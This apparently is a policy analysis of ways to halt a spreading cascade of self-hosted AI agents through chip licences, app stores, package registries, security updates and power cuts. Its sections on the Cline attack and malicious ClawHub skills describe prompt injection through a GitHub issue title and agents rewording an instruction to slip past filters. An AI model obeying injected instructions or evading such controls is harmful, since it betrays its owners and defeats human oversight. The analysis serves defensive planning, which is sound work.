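Nvidia opposes any built-in means of disabling a chip. David Reber, its chief security officer, argues in the August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a permanent control outside the owner's power would be a weakness that criminals and hostile states could exploit. His example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the 1990s that gave the US government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and it undermined trust in American products. Reber accepts tools that let an owner find or erase a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

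Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since customers abroad may not want to run hospital or banking systems on chips that an American official can turn off. Days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained such a control.

Supporters of licences reply that a licence doesn't have to be a back door. Aarne, Fist and Withers say that their mechanisms don't require secret monitoring of users. A chip that only checks a signature and counts down sends no data and accepts no command to switch off. Several organisations could share the power to sign, so that no single government or thief could misuse it.

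This reply is stronger against a stolen key than against a halt in licensing. Thieves who stole the key for signing licences could keep forbidden chips running, but they couldn't use it to stop anybody's chip, whereas a stolen key to a remote off switch could stop every chip at once. But if the licensing body stopped issuing licences, through a technical fault, an attack or a political decision, every chip would stop once its current licence ran out.

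Nvidia has failed to keep such keys safe before. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole company data that included certificates for signing software, and other criminals then used these to make malware look genuine. The breach supports Reber's worry about theft and shows that chip owners already depend on secrets that Nvidia keeps.

### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

The same hackers demanded that Nvidia remove a restriction it had built into its gaming cards. This restriction is the closest thing to a real-world test of limiting what people do with GPUs at home.

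In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because "miners" were buying them to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by repeating a particular calculation. To leave more cards for gamers, Nvidia announced in February that its new RTX 3060 would detect this calculation and perform it at about half speed. It offered miners a separate line of products. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards, but not to cards it had already sold.

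Nvidia had linked the chip, its firmware and the card's driver to prevent owners from removing the limit. Nvidia itself caused the first failure when, within three weeks of the card's release, it published a test driver that accidentally left the limit off for some users. By August 2021, third-party mining software could recover about 70% of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, about 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, a mining company released software that restored full speed.

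The limiter lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum changed its rules and no longer needed miners. Nvidia's drivers reportedly stopped applying the limit the next month.

A manufacturer can restrict one use of a consumer card without disabling the rest, and the restriction can hold for months even when owners could make money by defeating it. Cryptocurrency mining was easy for Nvidia to target because every miner ran the same calculation. A harmful agent, however, performs the same multiplications as a harmless chatbot, and some games and photo editors use similar ones to sharpen images. A limiter could perhaps recognise language models in general, but it would then slow them for every user.

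Miners also had more reason to evade a restriction than most owners in the test case, who would want the faulty instruction gone.

### Where proposals stop

Proposals for controlling AI hardware usually set a boundary between data centres and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans. The agreement would allow more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can do as much computation as several dozen top gaming cards. Inspectors would at first need physical access, while the countries developed ways to monitor use on the chip itself.

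Under these rules, a household could keep its GPU and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable anyway. They aim to stop the training of more capable models.

They recognise that the boundary might not last. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after three. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. If these restrictions failed, they expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and that monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

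Ansari starts from a different problem, how to control models after training. He rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting their use, and finds that 15 already have some technical basis in commercial products. The ratings are mostly his own judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

Those ratings cover large commercial providers, which run the model themselves and can monitor or refuse requests. Ansari doesn't rate models on consumer hardware separately, but treats them as a limit on how far his results apply. Even among commercial providers, readiness holds only if the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium ability to evade controls. The owner of a self-hosted agent is both provider and user, so if the owner won't cooperate, there is no company running the model to enforce the rules.

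### Operating licences in the test case

At present, control over hardware gains no time in the test case, because it doesn't extend to the cards already in homes.

Suppose instead that a country required an operating licence for every new processor able to run an agent, including those in homes, and that owners replaced a sixth of their processors each year. Coverage among all 100,000 agents would rise by 0.1 a year to 0.6, since 60% of the agents run at home. If the licensing body could stop all licensed home processors instantly at hour 3, it would gain about 13 minutes after one year, 50 minutes after three years and 3 hours after six. The licences would add little for rented servers, which hosting companies can already stop.

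But a licence that runs out doesn't stop a chip instantly. If renewal times are spread evenly, only one in twelve daily licences runs out in any two hours. The next table shows the gain after full replacement if the body refuses all renewals from hour 3 onwards:

| How long each licence lasts | Time gained |
|---|---|
| 30 days | about 6 seconds |
| 1 day | about 3 minutes |
| 1 hour | about 2.2 hours |

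Only hourly licences would do much against this cascade. With these, an hour-long failure of the licensing system would stop every licensed processor in the country. Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025 took most of a day to clear. A monthly licence would easily outlast such an outage, but it would be useless against the cascade. The licensing body could add a command that cancels licences immediately, but that would create the kill switch that Nvidia objects to.

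Like an internet provider, the licensing body would need someone to tell it which households have affected agents. Otherwise it would have to refuse everyone, assuming it had the legal authority to do so. If one household in five had a licensed processor, refusing everyone would stop the processors in 6 million households to reach 60,000 agents, or 99 households without an agent for every one with an agent.

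A licence scheme would be more useful against a harmful campaign that lasted for months, because investigators would have time to find the chips and refuse to renew their licences. But people who expected a refusal could keep their old cards or buy unlicensed ones second-hand, so even six years of sales might not produce the coverage the calculation assumes.

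## App stores, operating systems and software updates

Nobody can switch off the processor in a home computer from a distance, but Microsoft, Apple and Google can already change the software on it. Their influence over which programs people run is often described as control of "the app store", which covers four separate powers:

- Refusing to list a program keeps it out of a store, so new users must find it elsewhere.
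- Revoking a signature can stop a program from starting. Developers sign programs with a secret key, and some systems check with the company that approved the key before they open the program.
- Built-in malware protection can find a program on the machine and delete or disable it.
- An update can change a program, or the system underneath it.

Refusing to list a program doesn't affect copies people already have. The other three powers can, but they vary from system to system.

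### Who holds each power

| System | Refuse to list | Revoke the signature | Remove as malware | Change by update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOS | Apple, for nearly all apps | Apple; the app stops opening | Apple relies on revocation | Apple |
| Android | Google, for its own store | Google can block new installations | Google, through Play Protect | Google and phone makers |
| macOS | Apple, for its own store | Apple, for programs the system checks | Apple, through XProtect | Apple |
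| Windows | Microsoft, for its own store | Usually only a warning | Microsoft, through Defender | Microsoft |
| Linux | Each distribution, for its own library | Nobody, on a normal installation | Nobody, on a normal installation | Each distribution, for its own packages |

Apple has the most control on the iPhone, which runs only programs with a signature that Apple accepts. In January 2019, Apple revoked a certificate meant only for Facebook's employee apps, because Facebook had also used it to give the public an app that collected their data. This disabled both that app and the ones Facebook's staff used for buses and lunch menus. One certificate can cover many programs, so revoking it may stop harmless ones too.

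A Mac also checks signatures, but mainly on programs that a browser has marked as downloads. Command-line tools don't usually add that mark. Windows warns about unfamiliar programs, but a revoked certificate rarely stops one that is already installed. Microsoft has more power through Defender, a malware scanner that receives new rules several times a day. Defender stops blocking malware if the owner installs another antivirus program, and the owner can restore a file it has removed.

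Linux comes in many versions, called distributions, each with its own maintainers. The maintainers sign the software packages they distribute, and the system checks the signature when it installs a package but not each time the program starts. Many servers install security updates automatically. These updates have full rights over the machine and could in principle delete another program, but the maintainers publish their changes, so outsiders would probably notice.

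People usually install OpenClaw from the command line, without an app store. It is written in JavaScript and runs inside Node.js, a program that thousands of other applications use. The only signature a system could check belongs to Node.js, and revoking it would disable those other applications as well. An operating system vendor could still use malware protection and updates against OpenClaw. On Windows, however, OpenClaw's developers have recommended running it inside a Linux environment that Windows provides, and Defender by default monitors little of what happens there.

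Phones matter less. iOS gives users no command line. On Android, the Termux app provides one. Google can check Termux itself but does not separately register the programs that people install inside it.

### Android developer verification

Google is extending its control over Android to apps from outside its own store. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android devices, which are those it has approved to carry its services, would block normal installation of apps unless the developers had verified their identity and registered the apps. The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for seven participating stores. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the requirement will extend to all countries starting in January 2027, first for the same seven stores and then, over several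 months, for every source of apps. By Google's count, registered apps already account for more than 99% of installations.

There are three ways around the requirement:

- Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification.
- Anyone can install an unregistered app from a connected computer with Android Debug Bridge, a tool for developers, as Google (2026) explains.
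- An "advanced flow" lets experienced users accept the risk on the phone itself.

*Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) sets out the steps of the advanced flow for allowing unregistered apps. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Users do this once and can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Forsythe, who manages app safety for Android at Google, says the one-day wait is meant to protect people from scammers who keep them on the phone and talk them through the security warnings.

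More than 30 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Free Software Foundation, oppose the scheme. In an open letter of February 2026, published by Nextcloud (2026), they argue that developers who don't use Google's store shouldn't need Google's permission, and that Android's existing protections are sufficient. They also warn that a central register would let Google disable any app on every Android device. According to TechSpot, the scheme is also a poor fit for F-Droid, a free software library that signed the letter, because it connects each app to its developer, whereas F-Droid signs every app with its own key.

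Jacobs, in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*, reports that Google had already promised the advanced flow in November 2025 after criticism of its original plan. This concession addresses the complaint that users would lose all choice, but does little to limit Google's power to change the rules later. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* objects that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google can update without changing Android itself, so Google could tighten or remove the exception at any time. Beginning in June 2026, most phones also automatically installed the component that checks registration.

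Few self-hosted agents run on phones, so verification would hardly affect the test case. But it shows that a company can add a check to devices people already own. Nvidia has not done this with operating licences for chips.

### Package and skill registries

A registry is an online library from which programs fetch other programs. npm is the main registry for JavaScript and PyPI is the main one for Python. GitHub hosts source code, and ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw. Staff at these services can delete a package, close an account or reject an upload. These measures affect Windows, macOS and Linux machines, including rented servers, but they don't remove installed copies.

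Registries have the most influence over a cascade when it spreads through them. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' publishing keys and used them to add itself to more packages on the npm registry. GitHub, which owns npm, deleted more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained the worm's known code. Without the block, each infected developer could have infected others.

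The same could happen with add-ons for agents. In September 2026 an attacker published three malicious versions of an OpenClaw plugin on npm, apparently from a hijacked account. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the malware started with OpenClaw's gateway and ran again when the agent recalled a memory in response to a prompt. It stole passwords and keys, including those for npm and PyPI. Text in the program suggested it could use them to republish other packages, though the researchers who examined the malware called it only a potential worm.

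ClawHub faced a larger attack, known as ClawHavoc, early in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) says researchers found more than 230 harmful skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The skills imitated useful tools, such as those for trading cryptocurrency. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 harmful skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill without proving their identity.

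ClawHub took days to remove many of the malicious skills, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* (2026) found that its mass removal, which left 3,498 skills, had missed some. On 16 February, two weeks after the public warning, Koi (2026), which first exposed the campaign, counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700 on ClawHub. Nobody has a reliable count of the copies that users had installed by then, partly because the attackers inflated the download figures.

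ClawHub also began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that compares files with known malware. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that VirusTotal calculates a fingerprint for each skill, uses a language model to judge what the skill does, and repeats the scan daily. Repeated scans are necessary because an update can make a harmless skill malicious. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers copied popular skills and added malicious code later, and that one family of copies had 1.7 million downloads by August 2026.

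*After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed about whether 23,702 of them, or 38%, were harmful. A registry that deleted everything any scanner flagged would probably remove many lawful skills. Deleting only what all three flagged would miss more malicious ones, and some malware passes all of them. In November 2026 researchers found an infected skill in a public directory after three automated services had approved it, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. The malware used a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ to load its own code, then set Defender to ignore it. An agent with full rights over its machine could do the same.

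Removal of malicious skills can be fairly thorough over a few months. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub made on 20 April. Only 23 were still identifiable on ClawHub on 15 July, all with a warning label. The study doesn't show how quickly each of the others disappeared.

### How an attack on Cline installed OpenClaw

The attack on the coding assistant Cline shows how quickly somebody can use a registry to put an agent on other people's machines. Cline's developers had set up an AI model to read the problem reports that users submitted on GitHub, and had let it run commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that anyone could hide instructions in a report's title and use them to reach the keys for publishing Cline. A researcher privately warned the company on 1 January 2026, but it acted only after he published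 the flaw on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong npm key.

On 17 February, at 11:26 UTC, an intruder used the remaining key to publish a new version of Cline on npm. The only addition was a line that installed OpenClaw on any machine that installed this version. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports that the company's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours after the attack began.

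By then npm had recorded about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines affected was probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Microsoft's researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. If downloads came at a steady rate, withdrawing the package half an hour after publication would have limited the total to about 250.

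The corrected version of Cline did not uninstall OpenClaw. Users had to find and remove it themselves, so those who missed the announcement may still have it. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is lawful software and that the attacker added no malicious code. A malware scanner would therefore have been unlikely to flag it, even though the owners had not chosen to install an agent.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

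An automatic update can reach far more machines than the Cline attack did, and much faster. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files that describe new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty one. The file's new rules required 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing piece.

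CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, less than 1% of the total, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That estimate leaves out smaller companies, public services and other countries.

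Repair was much slower because many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Staff often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike said 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the faulty update.

A rule that disables one agent program should do far less damage than a crash of the whole system, and the machine could still receive a correction. But a mistaken rule could delete a file that other programs need. The usual precaution is to send an update to a small group first and watch for problems. CrowdStrike has since done more of this with its threat files. In the test case, the number of affected agents could quadruple during an hour of such trials.

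### Would people turn updates off?

The main objection to using security updates to stop lawful programs is that people would stop trusting the updates. They might turn updates off and become easier targets for ordinary attacks. Slammer and WannaCry both spread through flaws for which Microsoft had already released a fix.

*Betrayed by Updates* (2014), an interview study of Windows users by Kami Vaniea, Emilee Rader and Rick Wash, found that people who had a bad experience with one update often avoided later ones, including security updates. Even an unwelcome change to a program's appearance could put them off. Companies seem less easily deterred. CrowdStrike reported for the quarter to October 2024 that it was still keeping 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers, though many had contracts and couldn't quickly switch to a competitor.

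Apple has removed part of a lawful program before. In July 2019 a researcher revealed that the video-calling program Zoom installed a hidden web server on Macs that stayed after the owner uninstalled Zoom. Apple deleted the server with a silent update. Few people protested, but Zoom supported the removal and few owners wanted the server. People who depend on an agent for their work would probably protest more.

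None of these cases measures what happens when a security update stops a program that its owner wants to keep. The evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Even a small effect could matter, because many more people receive the updates than run agents. If one household in a hundred turned updates off, 300,000 households in the test-case country would be less protected, five times the number with an agent.

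A company could reduce this risk by pausing the agent instead of deleting it, explaining why, and letting the owner restart it. Restarting would require a confirmation that the agent can't provide. Google has a similar problem with Play Protect, its scanner for Android, because criminals can trick users into letting them turn it off (The Hacker News, 2026). Google's *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* says that Android already prevents users from turning off Play Protect during a call with an unknown contact.

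### Detection rules and updates in the test case

No survey shows which operating systems home agents use. Suppose that the 60,000 home agents are split evenly among four arrangements, that all the rented servers run Linux, and that every agent is an OpenClaw installation:

| Arrangement | Agents | Built-in scanner that could stop OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 15,000 | Defender |
| Linux environment inside Windows | 15,000 | None by default |
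| macOS | 15,000 | XProtect |
| Linux at home | 15,000 | None by default |
| Linux on rented servers | 40,000 | None by default |

Microsoft and Apple could together reach at most 30,000 agents, a coverage of 0.3. If both stopped OpenClaw at hour 3, they would gain about 50 minutes. If a fifth of those machines didn't receive the rule in time, the gain would fall to under 40 minutes. Revoking a signature would gain no time unless the companies were willing to disable Node.js for everyone.

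Before issuing a rule against the faulty instruction, defenders need a copy of it and must find a feature that every copy shares and lawful files lack. They must also test the rule on ordinary software. The rule may fail if agents reword the instruction, as with content filtering. Defenders could instead write a rule against all of OpenClaw, whose files they can study in advance. At hour 3, that rule would stop about 1,800 affected agents and 28,200 unaffected ones, which is still far more selective than shutting down home broadband.

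Stopping the spread is easier if the instruction is in a ClawHub skill that every agent must download before it acts. ClawHub can then prevent further infections on every operating system by deleting the skill. If it did so within half an hour, only about 200 agents would be affected. If it took eight hours, as Cline's correction did, the deletion would spare about 1,500 of the 100,000 agents. If it took days, as with ClawHavoc, it would spare none.

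OpenClaw's developers could also publish a version that rejects the instruction. The update could reach all five groups in the table and would leave the agents working. But npm doesn't update installed packages automatically, so the fix reaches a machine only when the owner, a scheduled task or the agent installs it. If 30% of agents received it at hour 3, the gain would be the same 50 minutes. Compulsory automatic updates could bring coverage close to 100%, but anyone who stole the publishing key could then send a harmful version to almost every agent just as quickly.

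## Electricity

A power cut stops any desktop computer, whatever software it runs. Electricity companies know where their customers live, and many can disconnect a home remotely. But they don't know which customers run agents, and an agent's computer uses about as much power as ordinary household equipment.

### Where the supply can be cut

Power stations send electricity over high-voltage lines to substations, and local lines called feeders carry it from there to homes. A feeder often serves a thousand homes or more. Local utilities run the feeders and usually the meters, while a grid operator balances supply and demand across a region.

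| What loses power | Who decides | Time to take effect | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home, through its smart meter | The local utility or electricity supplier | Usually minutes | The rest of the household |
| One feeder | The local utility's control room | Minutes | Everyone on the feeder |
| One large site | The grid operator, through the utility | From 30 minutes to a day in Texas | The site's own customers, unless it has backup power |
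| Part of a region, in a rotating outage | The grid operator sets the amount and utilities choose the feeders | Minutes | Everyone on those feeders |

Smart meters send their readings to the electricity company automatically, and many contain a switch that lets staff cut off the power remotely. About 72% of American electricity meters were smart meters in 2022, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Companies mainly use the switch when somebody moves out or doesn't pay. Many places require companies to warn customers before disconnecting them for unpaid bills, and protect customers who depend on medical equipment.

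The same switch is a target for attackers. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that someone who took over a power company's command system could black out a large number of homes. One of their remedies was to limit how quickly the system can disconnect customers. This limit would also slow a company trying to stop thousands of agents.

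Grid operators use rotating outages to deal with electricity shortages. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, starts the outage and each local utility follows its own procedure, according to the electricity supplier Constellation. A utility normally disconnects some feeders briefly, then reconnects them and disconnects others. During the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. Utilities spared the feeders that served hospitals and other essential customers, which left too few feeders to rotate the outages among, and some homes had no power for days.

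### What a home agent draws

Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at up to 575 watts. A card that generates text for one person usually draws less than its limit, because it spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. Small computers need far less power. Apple measured the basic 2024 Mac mini, which can run modest models, at 4 watts when idle and 65 at full load.

A figure of 300 watts is therefore plausible for a gaming computer while its model is working, and too high for a small machine or one that is waiting for a message. At 300 watts each, the home agents in the test case draw:

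60,000 × 300 W = 18 MW

An agent's computer running at 300 watts all day would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours, about a quarter of an average American home's daily consumption. A home dehumidifier may also draw about 300 watts, and a kettle draws several times as much for a few minutes. A utility could look for homes with an unusually steady load, but it would also find homes with freezers, heated fish tanks and ventilation fans. An agent that works for a few minutes each hour would barely change the meter reading.

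A large data centre is much easier to find than a home agent. One planned AI site in Texas would draw 260 megawatts, more than 14 times as much as all 60,000 home agents together. Utilities must study such a site before connecting it, and grid operators increasingly keep their own records. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* describes a registry that PJM, the grid operator for Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast, scheduled to start on 12 October 2026. Utilities must report customers with high electricity use at a single site, so no home agent would appear in the registry.

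### China's search for cryptocurrency miners

China has tried to shut down banned computing by cutting off its electricity. Bitcoin miners run machines that make guesses, and a correct guess earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. China had about half of the world's Bitcoin hashrate before the government acted, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered its power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days, and other provinces also closed mines. A nationwide ban followed in September.

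The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Bitcoin mining in China fell to zero in July and August 2021 but rebounded in September to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, Forkast reports. By January 2022, by its estimates, China had 21.11% of the world total, second to the United States with 37.84%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the return to covert mining.

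The fall to zero probably exaggerates the ban's effect. Cambridge got its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their work and share the rewards. Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* names BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC among these pools. The pools record where a miner appears to connect from, and a miner can hide their real location by relaying the connection through another country. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners seem to have done this until they judged it safe to stop. Some of the mines that appeared to return in September may therefore have been running all summer.

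The fall from about half to about a fifth is better evidence that the ban had a real effect, though miners still hiding in January would also lower the second figure. Mining in China continued over the longer term. Bitcoin News reports an estimate by Luxor, a mining company, that China had 14.06% of the world's hashrate four years after the ban, or 145 exahashes per second. This hashrate is almost five times the September 2021 figure because the world's total had grown so much, although Luxor and Cambridge may have used different methods.

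The covert mines used far more electricity than the home agents in the test case would. The Antminer S19 Pro, one of the most efficient mining machines of 2021, made about 110 trillion guesses, or hashes, a second and drew 3,250 watts. Matching the mines' 30.47 exahashes (30.47 quintillion guesses) a second would have taken about 277,000 of these machines and 900 megawatts, 50 times the agents' 18 megawatts. Older machines would have used more electricity for the same output.

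Miners are also easier to find individually. A single S19 Pro draws as much power as eleven home agents, runs day and night and is very noisy. Miners often put thousands of machines in one building, near cheap power. Most join a pool for steady income, so many of their connections go to a few pools. Self-hosted agents have no equivalent of a pool. China's government had months to search for miners and could give orders to state-owned power companies, yet a large industry survived. Searching for agents by their electricity use would probably find fewer of them, and hardly any within a few hours.

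### Texas and the power to switch off large sites

Grid operators have better tools for large sites. ERCOT's inability to reduce the consumption of large users in an emergency was one of the problems behind a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* provides for several kinds of reduction:

- Sites with backup generators: in an emergency, ERCOT can have the utility require a large site to run its own generators or use less power. ERCOT must first have used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market. The rule covers new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts whose generators can meet at least half of their demand.
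- Forced outages: utilities must prepare to cut off customers who connect to the high-voltage grid after 2025, and install any equipment this needs before connecting them. Certain essential factories and gas facilities are exempt.
- Paid reductions: large users can offer to use less power in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.
- Sites beside power stations: the state's Public Utility Commission can make a new large site reduce its consumption as a condition of sharing an existing power station's connection to the grid.

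White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes how the commission applied this last power in July 2026 to the planned 260-megawatt AI data centre next to a wind farm. The data centre must disconnect from ERCOT's grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction and is not paid for doing so. ERCOT should give an hour's warning when it can. The commission had already imposed a similar duty on a neighbouring data centre, so together the two must give up 525.5 megawatts, although the wind farm can produce only 265.5.

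The developers called this double counting. The commission replied that if only one data centre stopped, the other would use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests that the order could become an early template for similar sites. Amazon's request to take half the output of a Texas nuclear plant may be the next test. *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* (Energy News Beat) reports that ERCOT and the commission's staff recommend the same 30-minute limit, and that the commission has until 12 December 2026 to decide.

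The law's stated aims are to support business, keep the grid reliable and avoid leaving other customers to pay for lines that nobody uses. It applies regardless of what a site's computers are doing, so ERCOT couldn't invoke these powers just because agents there were causing harm. Current AI laws don't cover the power supply either. An order may not stop the computing, because a site can comply by switching to its own generators. The developers beside the wind farm are also building 933 megawatts of gas turbines that won't connect to the grid. ERCOT told Utility Dive that sites with no grid connection would generally fall outside its connection process.

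Texas also wants data centres to stay connected to the grid unless they are told to disconnect. Many data centres switch to batteries automatically when the voltage dips. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in Virginia did this at almost the same moment, and grid operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's utility commission has approved rules on staying connected through such disturbances. An official who ordered many data centres off at once to stop the agents inside would risk causing the instability these rules are meant to prevent.

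The wider Texas rules are still changing. In August 2026 the governor paused new data-centre connections for an audit of the sites waiting to join the grid. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission adopted standards for connecting large users in September, after dropping a proposed non-refundable fee. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the governor lost re-election in November to a candidate who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws. ERCOT planned to present its full findings on 10 December.

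Powers are weaker or different in other parts of the United States. PJM asked for rules that would have let it cut off some large new users first, but the federal energy regulator, FERC, refused and left that choice to the states. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares new proposals from six regional grid operators and finds no single national approach. Some of the main differences concern when an operator may reduce a site's supply.

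### What an outage costs

Economists measure the cost of an outage by the value of lost load, the loss for each megawatt-hour that customers wanted but didn't receive. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated it for Britain's government and energy regulator by asking households and small businesses to choose between imaginary outages with different amounts of compensation. Households wanted roughly £7,000 to £12,000 per megawatt-hour for an hour's outage, depending on the season and time of day. That was about 50 to 80 times the price they paid for electricity. Small businesses wanted more, and the average for both groups at a winter peak was £16,940.

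If a home uses one kilowatt on average, each hour without power costs the household £7 to £12. Cutting power to whole areas without knowing which homes run agents disconnects 499 other households for each agent in the test case, as a broadband shutdown would. Stopping one agent this way costs £3,500 to £6,000 an hour, excluding the damage to shops, factories and trains in the same area.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The grid failed in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, and full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The blackout affected some 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, and The Sun Malaysia describes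 paralysed cities and passengers stranded on trains.

News organisations linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout, including three members of a family apparently poisoned by a generator's fumes. Early estimates of Spain's economic loss ranged from €1.6 billion, by the country's main business association, to as much as €4.5 billion, by analysts at the bank RBC. The British study's figure of £16,940 per megawatt-hour gives a result in the same range. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts, so if the average customer waited eight hours for power, the loss was about £3.5 billion, or €4 billion, which, like the other estimates, does not include a value for the deaths.

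This blackout was accidental, and a planned outage should do less harm. When utilities disconnect feeders in stages, the rest of the grid keeps running and they can restore power within minutes. But disconnecting millions of homes at once could bring down the whole grid, because power stations would suddenly produce far more electricity than customers were using. The Iberian blackout was the first known to result from excessive voltage, although ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, including generators that disconnected. Restarting a dead grid is slow, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that observers considered even 16 hours an impressive recovery. A government that planned to switch off every home for an hour could therefore leave the country without electricity for most of a day.

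### Completed actions and lost records

Cutting the power doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Emails it has sent stay sent, other agents keep the instructions they have received, and payments confirmed on a blockchain remain valid. The power cut can also prevent the agent from finishing a repair, such as restoring files it had moved.

Cutting the power may destroy evidence too. A computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power fails, which can include recent messages and log entries not yet saved to disk. An interrupted write can also damage a file. Investigators may then be unable to work out which instruction an agent followed, where it came from or which agents received it next. A hosting company can avoid this by pausing a rented server with its memory intact.

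It is unclear how often agents would lose important records. The developers in the Texas case argued that even a 30-minute shutdown could cause hardware failures and data loss. They had a commercial reason to say so, and the commission treated such damage as a risk they had accepted in return for a faster connection. A home computer loses power without warning when a utility disconnects its feeder line.

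A power outage, unlike an electromagnetic pulse, leaves the machine intact. If the owner has set the computer and OpenClaw to start automatically, the agent may resume when the power returns, before anyone has looked at the machine.

### Power cuts in the test case

At hour 3, about 3,600 homes have affected agents. If a utility could identify these homes, and each new case immediately, it would gain the same 3 hours by cutting their power as an internet provider would by isolating them, but the households would also lose their lights and heating.

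Feeders serve too many homes for utilities to target agents by disconnecting selected feeders. With 2,000 homes on each, the average feeder has four agents, and if the agents are spread at random, only about one feeder in 50 has none. Even if the utilities knew which feeders had an affected agent at hour 3, they would have to disconnect about one feeder in five, with some 6.4 million homes, to reach the 3,600 affected agents.

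Cutting the grid supply to data centres would do little about the 40,000 agents on rented servers. Data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or more, and the cascade is almost over within ten hours. The calculations below therefore count only home agents and assume that none of them runs on a battery:

| Measure from hour 3 | Homes without power at any time | Delay for each hour | Hours needed to gain 3 hours |
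|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating outage across a third of homes | 10 million | 12 minutes | 15 |
| All homes disconnected | 30 million | 36 minutes | 5 |

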